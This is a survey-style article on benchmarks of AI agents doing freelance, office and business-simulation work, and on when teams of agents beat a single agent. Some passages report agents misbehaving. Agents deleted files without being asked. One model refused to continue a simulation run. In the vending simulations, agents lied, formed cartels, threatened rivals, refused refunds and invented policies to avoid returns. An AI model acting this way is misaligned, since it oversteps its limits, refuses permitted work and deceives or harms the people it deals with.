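At launch, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking means watching a video or playing a game.

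By July the faults were harder to see. Claude Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and a client would still have rejected it.

Longer projects were no less likely to pass, so METR's time horizons don't apply to this kind of work. The models still couldn't transcribe music in July, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

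### Office tasks spread over many files

Much of the Remote Labor Index is design and media work, so a low score may be weak evidence of how an agent would do in the manufacturer's finance department. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to that department's. The researchers work at Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers.

Teams of experienced professionals first spent five to ten days acting out a project. In one, consultants planned a wellness company's expansion abroad, with one expert playing the customer. They exchanged emails, did research, and made spreadsheets and slides. The 33 projects left an average of 166 files each. Agents can search and edit these files with tools for mail, chat, calendars, documents and spreadsheets.

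The experts then wrote 480 tasks, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in a separate set of annual accounts. The arithmetic is a single division, but the agent has to find both files and take the right number from each. Most tasks require only a written answer, while 58 require the agent to create or edit a file.

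Each task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average, and the agent must meet all of them. When other experts did 96 of the tasks, they took an average of 1.4 hours. Each agent attempted every task eight times:

| Model, January 2026 | Average success (pass@1) | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
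| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in all eight attempts on 13% of the tasks, in some attempts on 23%, and in none on 63%. If its chance of success had been 24% on every task, it would have solved 89% of them at least once and almost none all eight times. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average success rate, but Claude was more consistent. Gemini 3 Pro solved more tasks at least once, which would help a company only if it could tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

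The tasks are harder than a random sample of office work, because the experts could see leading agents' answers while writing the tasks and changed them so that the agents would make mistakes. The low scores also leave out some useful partial work. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average.

Agents occasionally deleted files, though no task called for it. This happened in 36 of 30,720 runs. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these, or about one in every 180 of its runs. At that rate, a company that runs a process hundreds of times a week could expect deletions regularly.

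These figures are for models that are now about a year old. Newer scores are hard to compare with January's because, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Mercor changed the benchmark's software in July and its public leaderboard uses the models' highest reasoning setting.

### Specialist work in 55 fields

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond banking, consulting and law to 55 fields of computer-based work. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. The researchers published 150 of the 1,490 tasks and kept most of the others private so that developers can't train models on them.

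Programs grade most of the results. In many tasks, a result that fails a basic initial test scores zero. For example, if an agent plans the path of a cutting machine and the tool would collide with something, the plan scores zero, however accurate the rest of the path is.

The researchers sorted the test tasks into three overlapping tiers. These are the June 2026 pass rates, for full credit only:

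| Tier | What it contains | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 tasks that leading agents can partly do | 38.1% | 34.3% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 tasks covering every field | 22.7% | 20.9% |
| Last-Exam | 38 of the hardest tasks | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | | 24.0% | 22.0% |

No combination of model and harness solved more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. That tier is meant for tasks that most agents fail, so a score near zero shows how much room for improvement the benchmark has. The Full-Spectrum tier is a better guide to how agents do on typical work, and its top score was 23.6%, from GPT-5.5 in the researchers' own harness.

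Spending much more did not produce a better result. Running the three tiers cost about $2,400 with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and $570 with GPT-5.5 in Codex. GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness cost only $180 and still passed 20.7% of the tasks.

Sun and colleagues also found that in about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. It often wrote a quick script where an expert would have used the field's own software. Agents in EnterpriseOps-Gym also seemed to struggle with planning, since they did much better when given an expert's plan.

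### How far to trust the grades

Two people can disagree about whether a report is good enough, and they can also agree by luck. Suppose two judges each accept a random 10% of the work they see. They will still agree 82% of the time, mostly because both reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges agree on 80% of cases when chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.6.

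Correcting for chance agreement matters for the Remote Labor Index. At launch, its judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would have agreed about as often. The researchers' audit of every result marked as a success is better evidence that the early passes were real. Now that about 40% of projects pass, chance agreement is roughly 52%, so 94.4% agreement would be impressive. However, Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

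Better criteria can make judges agree more. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, had agents build websites from designs made in Figma, a design program, and had three AI models grade how the agents worked. With criteria that a language model had written, the judges' average κ was 0.46. With criteria from experienced engineers, it rose to 0.60 on the same 92 runs. (This version of κ suits ratings from 1 to 5 and counts large disagreements more heavily.)

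The engineers' criteria refer to events that a judge can find in the log. For example, the judge can check whether the agent recorded the design's colors and fonts in a file before building the page, rather than whether it planned well. But the new version also had four criteria instead of eight, so the engineers' expertise may not explain the whole gain.

AI judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. When Gupta and Chandwani compared them with a human expert on individual runs, agreement (κ) was only 0.06 to 0.08, barely better than chance. The expert and the AI judges did agree on which harness was worst overall. Such judges may help a company choose between two products, but they can't determine whether a particular website is ready to publish.

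The Center for AI Safety had the same problem when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on older models matched the human pass rate, then tried it on newer models. The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects (17.9%), while people passed 15 (6.3%), so people rejected at least 28 of the 43 that the judge passed.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a bathroom redesign with realistic images made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to discover this, and today's agents are still weak at using such programs.

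AI grading worked much better in APEX-Agents, where Gemini 3 Flash marked whether each answer met each criterion. It matched human experts on 98.5% of 747 decisions, which works out to a κ of about 0.96. It worked better because experts had already turned each task into a few specific true-or-false statements. A company can do the same for a contract review it repeats every week, but for a one-off project, writing the criteria may take nearly as much thought as doing the work.

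Specific feedback also helps agents while they work. In LH-Bench, agents recovered from 70% of 590 errors. They recovered from more than 85% of faults such as syntax and build errors, where the software reports exactly what is wrong, but from only one in six unclear configuration errors.

### What a pass rate says about replacing a worker

Claude Fable 5.2's result of 41.3% shows that an agent with a complete brief can now do a large share of these freelance projects from start to finish, but not that a company could do without 41% of its freelancers.

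One reason is cost. A company that always tries the agent first, and hires a freelancer if the result is poor, saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the pass rate multiplied by the freelancer's price. For a $200 project, that limit is $83 at Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate and $32 at Claude Fable 5's. The July tests allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, so trying it on every small job could easily have cost more than it saved. The company is more likely to save money if it knows which kinds of project tend to pass and sends the agent only those.

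It also has to find out which results failed. The judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they had a professional's finished version beside the agent's. A client who orders a new floor plan has nothing to compare it with and may discover a wrong measurement only when the builder arrives. (How much such checks cost in long runs is a subject of its own.)

The tests also leave out clients changing their minds. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and each APEX-Agents task is a single message. As in the simulated companies, this makes the tests easier in some ways, since real briefs are often less complete, but harder in others, since the agent can't revise its work after feedback. A client who dislikes the prongs on a ring would normally ask for new ones rather than reject the whole design, and the agent might get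 them right the next time.

A job also involves more than projects. In a survey by Vidgen and colleagues, 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers reported spending only 47% of their time on the core tasks of their profession. The rest went to things like meetings, messages, administration and learning. Some of that would disappear if an agent did the core work, but somebody would still have to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result.

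Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the available credit. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

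## Running a simulated company for 500 days: CEO-Bench

Unlike a freelance project or office task, running a business doesn't end when the agent hands in its work, and the harm from a decision made in March may not appear until June. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run NovaMind, a simulated software company, for 500 days. In the July 2026 results, even the best model's best run ended with less money than a fixed strategy that uses no language model.

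### How the simulated company works

The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the company's cash on the last day. If cash ever falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent runs the company by writing Python programs that can call 34 tools. It can also search a database of 19 tables, including the company's subscriptions, support tickets and cash ledger. It can take any number of actions each simulated week. It sets prices and usage limits, divides advertising among channels and customer groups, pays for product development, buys server capacity and negotiates with large customers. In one example, a short program finds subscribers who pay more than $79 and gives each a discount.

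Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality for every price, and subscribes if the product meets that minimum. The agent never sees these limits or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network.

Satisfaction changes slowly, because the simulator computes it as a moving average:

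S_t = λ × S_{t−1} + (1 − λ) × (Q_t − R_t)

Here S_t is a customer's satisfaction on day t, Q_t is the quality the customer experiences, R_t is the quality they expect at that price, and λ sets how much the previous day's satisfaction counts. If the agent halves the support budget, cash improves the same day. Over the next few weeks, unanswered tickets pile up and lower the quality customers experience, so some cancel on their next billing day. The cancellations hurt the company's reputation, and its advertising then brings in fewer new customers. By then the agent has made many other decisions, any of which could have caused the decline.

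Competitors also periodically raise the quality customers expect, partly by copying 20% to 50% of the agent's general improvements. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy.

At the start of each week, the harness clears the agent's history and keeps only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The agent therefore has to resume running the business from its notes and the database about 70 times per run. If it decides to raise prices once a research project is finished, it will lose that plan at the next reset unless it writes it down.

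### Results by model

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. These results are from June 2026:

| Model | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | 2 |
| *Fixed strategy* | *$15.8 million* | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $390,000 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $98,000 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $70,000 | 2 |

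Five other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, went bankrupt every time.

Claude Fable 5 joined the list soon afterwards with $47.15 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. However, one of its three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that Fable 5 refused.

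A model's best run can be far better than its others. Chen and colleagues noted on their project page that only Fable 5 finished above $1 million more than once. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, made $27.8 million in one run and ended below its starting balance in the other two. All three runs used the same random seed, which fixes much of the simulated market's behavior, so most of the difference probably came from the model's choices. A company would get only one run, and with this model it would more likely have lost money.

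The scores also changed between versions of the paper. In the July version, Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million. Only Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished above $1 million, and none reached the fixed strategy's $15.8 million. The fixed strategy's result was the same as in June, so the drop must come from new runs or from parts of the setup that the strategy doesn't use. I would not put much weight on the exact ranking of the leading models, and newer models have come out since.

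The fixed strategy sells to a single customer group at set prices, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising, and stops spending if cash falls to $100,000. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions in the same simulated market and reported the best one. It also picks its advertising channel from the simulator's internal table, which the agents can't see. These advantages make the comparison unfair, but one sensible plan, applied consistently every week, was enough to beat every model in July.

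The paper includes no human players for comparison. It estimates that a perfect manager could finish with about $2.2 billion, but that manager would know everything the simulator hides.

### Good and bad runs over time

In its best July run, Fable 5 spent heavily at the start, and its cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30. An owner watching only the bank balance might have stopped it then. In the middle of the run, it repeatedly lost money and recovered as it tested prices, product spending and advertising. It was still adjusting its strategy late in the run, and it finished with $12.6 million.

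GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs in June lasted about 250 days on average, half as long as the run that finished with $21.3 million.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by repeatedly cutting spending, which kept the company running for all 500 days but left it with less than half of its starting money.

Many of the weaker models also made poor use of their own records. The database held enough history to work out which of five advertising channels suited each customer group. Random spending would have put 20% of the budget in the best channel, but most models put in less.

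The length of the run probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty. In a 50-day version, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, and removing the competitors made the full task much easier. The 50-day result is hard to interpret, though, because Fable 5's best run was also losing money on day 30. The harness also affects performance. Compared with their runs in the researchers' simple harness, Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, and both took fewer turns.

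### The vending machine that started it

CEO-Bench combines long runs with difficult business decisions. Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the AI safety company Andon Labs, tried to separate the two in an older test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), by making every task simple so that only the length of the run would be hard. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee, in runs of more than 20 million tokens.

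Even the best models of early 2025 failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that goods had arrived before they had, failed to restock the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. The failures did not clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so a longer window alone would probably not have prevented them.

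The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. According to Epoch AI, its score is the average of five runs, so one lucky run affects the score less than in CEO-Bench. Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average. Its balance grew fairly steadily once it had found workable suppliers and products, because it could then repeat what worked.

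In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's.

Agents earned some of this money in ways that no company could accept. Andon Labs, quoted by Gizmodo, called Opus 5 the best AI capitalist it had tested, but said it "lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds." The Harvard Gazette (2026) described other vending simulations in which agents invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. A simulated shop may keep the money it makes this way, even though the same conduct could drive away a real shop's customers or land it in court.

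The simulator can also be too generous. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and that it can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. CEO-Bench avoids this by having fixed rules decide almost everything. But cash is still an incomplete measure of a business. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped investing partway through, lived off the money it had made, and lost every customer. That run had the highest score in the first set of results, even though the company was worth little beyond its bank balance.

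*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Notes and logs are more informative. BestHub's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* reports that in YC-Bench, another year-long startup simulation, the more successful models wrote down which clients had cheated them and checked the list before accepting new orders.

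### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real money in 2025. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was responsible for stock, prices and staying solvent, while people did the physical work.

The Decoder reported that the shop lost money mainly because Claudius sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. It also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days.

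For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius a customer records system and a better web browser, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Another agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, with the job of setting targets and approving decisions. According to The Decoder, the shop became profitable and weeks with negative margins largely stopped.

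The supervising agent, which acted as chief executive, probably contributed little to the shop's improvement. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money in spite of this agent, and rated the required checks among the most useful changes. Those checks apply to every order, so they don't depend on an agent remembering earlier decisions. Because so much changed at once, the trial can't measure what each change contributed.

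Andon Labs has since delegated more to agents. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in company offices. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock and which suppliers to use. It now also runs a café and a shop where a lead agent directs helpers for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. The agent in charge of the San Francisco shop hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

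## One agent against a team on the same budget: the Google and MIT study

A second agent acting as chief executive did little to help Anthropic's office shop. Developers had already disagreed about whether extra agents help. In June 2025, two AI companies published opposite advice a day apart.

### The dispute of June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a team of agents that answers research questions, in which a lead sends several helpers to search at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, the team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the search among its helpers, but the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

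This kind of job suits teams best because the parts don't depend on each other and there is a lot to read. Running helpers in parallel and letting each use several tools at once cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic wrote that teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the larger token budget.

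Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against using teams of agents. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, gives the example of a team asked to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to fit them together. Sending the first two agents the full request doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes choices that the other can't see, such as a drawing style.

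The same could happen in the supplier job if one agent created the record under the firm's legal name and another filed the contract under its trading name. Neither would have broken a rule, but the next clerk wouldn't be able to find the contract. Yan recommended a single agent that works through one continuous history, with a separate model to compact that history.

The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's helpers only searched and read, and Anthropic warned against using teams when agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which included most programming. Yan mainly objected to agents making changes in parallel. Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now uses teams, and that they work best when one agent makes all the changes and the others advise it. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each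 set of code changes Devin submits, and works best when it hasn't seen Devin's earlier work. Yan still considers unstructured swarms of agents "mostly a distraction."

### How the study compares them

Both companies were arguing from experience with their own products. Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, ran a controlled comparison. The version they published in December 2025 tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. They have since expanded it to 260.

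The study compared a single agent with the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams described earlier. Teams usually had three working agents, plus a lead in the centralized design. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agent and the teams all had the same tools and task instructions.

The four original benchmarks are:

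- **Finance-Agent:** 50 questions for an entry-level analyst, which typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each.
- **BrowseComp-Plus:** 100 questions whose answers require combining information from several websites.
- **WorkBench:** 100 office tasks involving email, calendars, projects and customer records.
- **PlanCraft:** 100 tasks in the game Minecraft, where the agent has to make an item by combining materials in the right order.

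The expanded version adds 20 tasks from each of two programming tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

### Large gains and large losses

The team percentages in this table are changes relative to the single agent's average score. On Finance-Agent, for example, the single agent averaged 34.9% and a centralized team averaged 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
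|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% |

Hybrid teams did best of the four team types on PlanCraft, but they performed 39% worse than a single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, teams performed 3.5% worse, with a margin of error that includes both sizable gains and sizable losses.

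Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the tasks divide. In a financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs and a third compares competitors. In PlanCraft, each action uses up materials, which changes which actions are possible next. An agent without exact information about its teammates' actions will plan to use materials that are already gone.

Of the four benchmarks, WorkBench is the closest to the supplier job, and the choice of arrangement made little difference to scores on it. The best team scored 3.5 points higher than a single agent. Averaged across all four benchmarks, that type of team took more than three times as many turns as a single agent.

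The explanation is plausible, but each of the two extreme results comes from one benchmark, and PlanCraft, the only strictly sequential one, is a game. The researchers also gave each benchmark a complexity score. The scores for Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) were almost the same, although teams did very well on Finance-Agent and very badly on PlanCraft. The score is partly based on how much teams lost on the benchmark, so a company couldn't calculate it for a new workflow without first testing a team. It would have to look instead at which steps depend on earlier ones.

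EnterpriseOps-Gym offers some support for the explanation, since splitting a plan among helpers lowered scores there too.

### Dividing a fixed budget among four agents

Suppose a job has a budget of 4,800 tokens, the study's average for one attempt. A single agent can use all of it for the work. A team with a lead and three helpers might divide it equally, giving each agent 1,200 tokens. The lead uses its share to write assignments and combine the answers, and each helper uses 200 tokens for its report. Coordination therefore takes 1,800 tokens, more than a third of the budget, and leaves each helper 1,000 tokens, or 3,000 in total, for the work itself.

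A team can compare offers from three suppliers if each offer takes 1,000 tokens to analyze. The helpers work at the same time, and each has only one offer in its context. But if the job is to add one supplier and takes 2,500 tokens of connected reasoning, no helper can finish it alone. The first and second helpers each have to stop partway and hand over a summary. The team saves no time and loses any detail the summaries leave out.

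A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for an independent team, 26.1 for a decentralized team, 27.7 for a centralized team and 44.3 for a hybrid team. The paper's "coordination overhead" is the extra turns divided by the single agent's turns, so it is 285% for a centralized team and 515% for a hybrid one. If the token budgets were really equal, the average turn was about 670 tokens long for a single agent and about 170 for a centralized team.

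However, the budgets were probably less equal than that. Centralized teams and single agents had almost the same average success rate, 46.3% and 46.6%, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The published settings also allow a single agent 10 rounds of reasoning and a decentralized team 27 (three agents, three debates and three rounds in each). Perhaps the researchers matched the tokens used for reasoning but not those used for messages.

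If the teams did get a larger budget than the single agent, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against using teams for sequential work, and their gains on Finance-Agent are weaker evidence that teamwork itself helped.

The budget was also very small by current standards, since a single helper in a commercial product may use tens of thousands of tokens. A 200-token report takes up a sixth of a 1,200-token allowance but less than 1% of a 50,000-token one, so coordination might use a smaller share of the budget in a real product, unless the reports grow along with the work.

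### What "17.2 times" measures

Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average. Independent teams failed 63%, or 1.2 times as many, and centralized teams failed 53.7%, about the same as one agent. The study's most quoted figure, that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, is therefore not a measure of how much more often teams fail than single agents.

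The first version of the paper defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, but that ratio can't produce 17.2. The latest version treats the two as separate measures. According to that version, the 17.2 comes from analyzing the text agents write during a run, with the single agent's result as the denominator. The figure was 7.8 for decentralized teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams.

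By this measure, even a team with a lead has more errors in its working than a single agent. The lead mainly keeps the number of errors below that of a team where nobody checks.

A lead also changes which errors occur. Kim and colleagues found that agents working alone left out facts they had already established at a rate of 16 to 25%, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. The rate of contradictions was 12 to 19% for agents working alone and 9.1% in centralized teams. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents have more ways to communicate. For the supplier job, this suggests that a lead could help catch a forgotten contract clause, but that letting all the helpers message each other as well might create new mistakes.

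### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing between one agent and a team. If a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks, a team may help. Above that, a team brings little gain or makes things worse. The success rate depends on the tasks, so the same model can be above 45% in one kind of work and below it in another.

The 45% comes from an equation fitted to all the results. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, explain the calculation. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is:

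0.040 − 0.236 × s

Here s is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when s is about 0.17, a success rate of about 45%.

The evidence for this crossing point is weaker than it looks. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor, which the researchers present as confirming the rule, but this mainly shows that a model that does well alone also does well in a team. The latest version of the paper drops the first version's description of the equation as universal and offers the 45% figure as a practical guide.

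The researchers also checked the rule on the two added programming tests, where it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. The check was lenient because it compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams scored best, and because each score came from only 20 tasks. With so few tasks, an agent that really succeeds 40% of the time could easily score 30%, and an equally good team that scored 40% would then seem 10 points better.

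The published scores for nine models on the two tests can help a company decide in advance whether to use a centralized team. In the nine cases where the single agent scored 45% or more, the team always did worse. In the nine cases below 45%, the team did better in five, equally well in two and worse in two. The advice not to use a team when a single agent already does well therefore looks fairly dependable, even allowing for luck, but a low score is a much weaker reason to use one.

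### Predicting the best arrangement

The equation behind the 45% rule predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as the extra turns. It also multiplies some inputs together, because the effect of adding agents may depend on how well one agent does. To choose among the five arrangements, a user would calculate the predicted success rate for each and pick the highest.

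R² is the share of the variation in success rates that the equation explains. On configurations that the researchers left out when fitting the equation, R² was 0.513 in the first version. With six benchmarks it fell to 0.373, or 0.413 when ability was measured by how each model performs as an agent, so more than half of the variation is now unexplained.

The equation did better at ranking the arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a choice based on the model's ability alone. It can do this despite a low R² because it may misjudge how hard a benchmark is and still rank the five arrangements correctly.

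In a January 2026 summary, Kim and colleagues wrote that the equation finds the best strategy for 87% of "unseen tasks". The claim is more cautious in the latest version because the configurations tested came from benchmarks that the equation had already been fitted to. The 87% figure therefore doesn't show how well the equation would work on a company's own workflow, which would be new to it.

The researchers also tested the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three. Centralized or decentralized teams did best each time, and with GPT-5.2 the hybrid team scored 39%, less than the single agent's 45%. The newer models still benefited from the right kind of team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% alone to 50% in a decentralized team, while GPT-5.2 gained only three points.

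### One agent playing every part

Most teams consist of copies of one model with different instructions. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single agent could do the same work by playing each role in turn. They kept one conversation and added the next role's instructions to the end at each step. In the supplier job, the agent would first get the contract reader's instructions, then the finance clerk's, then the checker's.

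The single agent matched the teams on tests of programming, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, and it cost less. Part of the saving came from the key-value cache, which stores the model's calculations for text it has already processed. An agent that continues one conversation can reuse those calculations, while separate agents must each process the shared background again.

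Xu and colleagues also give a short proof that one agent and a team must get the same results if each role uses the same model and sees the same text. But many teams are designed so that their agents see different text. Cognition found that a reviewer with a fresh context did better than an agent that switched to reviewing after hours of writing. Most of Xu and colleagues' tests were also short, and their main model was GPT-4o mini, which is now very old. Their method rules out parallel work, since one agent plays the roles one after another.

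### A test with customers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in customer service with τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a phone company to the airline and the online shop. The team had a lead that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser that checked company policy. Yang and Shi limited the team's output tokens based on how many the single agent had used, and ran about 7,950 conversations with six small models.

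The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company and tied in the other. Its average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also made no measurable difference to the number of wrong changes to the database, which the adviser was mainly there to reduce.

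These results count heavily against this particular team, but it had a serious flaw. Its lead agent planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of the lead's instructions to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. A better-designed team would probably have lost by less, but the researchers didn't rerun the full experiment with the fix they built.

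Yang and Shi summarize two other comparisons that took account of the budget. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent did best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared automatically designed teams with asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. The teams mostly did worse and cost up to ten times as much.

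### Small models, leads and training

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, was more favorable to teams. It compared teams of small Qwen models with larger single models from the same family on GAIA, a test of questions that require tools. The small teams matched or beat the larger models, even when the larger ones also had tools.

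The single agent here was a different, larger model than the team's, so this result is consistent with the finding that one agent can match a team of the same model. The result is useful to a company that has to run small models on its own computers. It doesn't show whether one small agent with the whole team's budget would have done as well.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, the lead's ability mattered most. Letting the lead reason before acting brought the largest gains, while letting the helpers reason did little good or even harm. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, where a weak lead with strong helpers beat a strong lead with weak helpers in all three model families, though only by 2 to 5 points. *Gaia2* (2026) suggests that both matter. With Claude models as helpers, a team scored 16.2% under a Llama 4 Maverick lead and 29.3%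 under a Claude lead. Replacing Llama helpers with Claude ones also raised the score under either lead. A company that wants to save money by using a cheaper model for part of a team would have to test which roles that model can handle.

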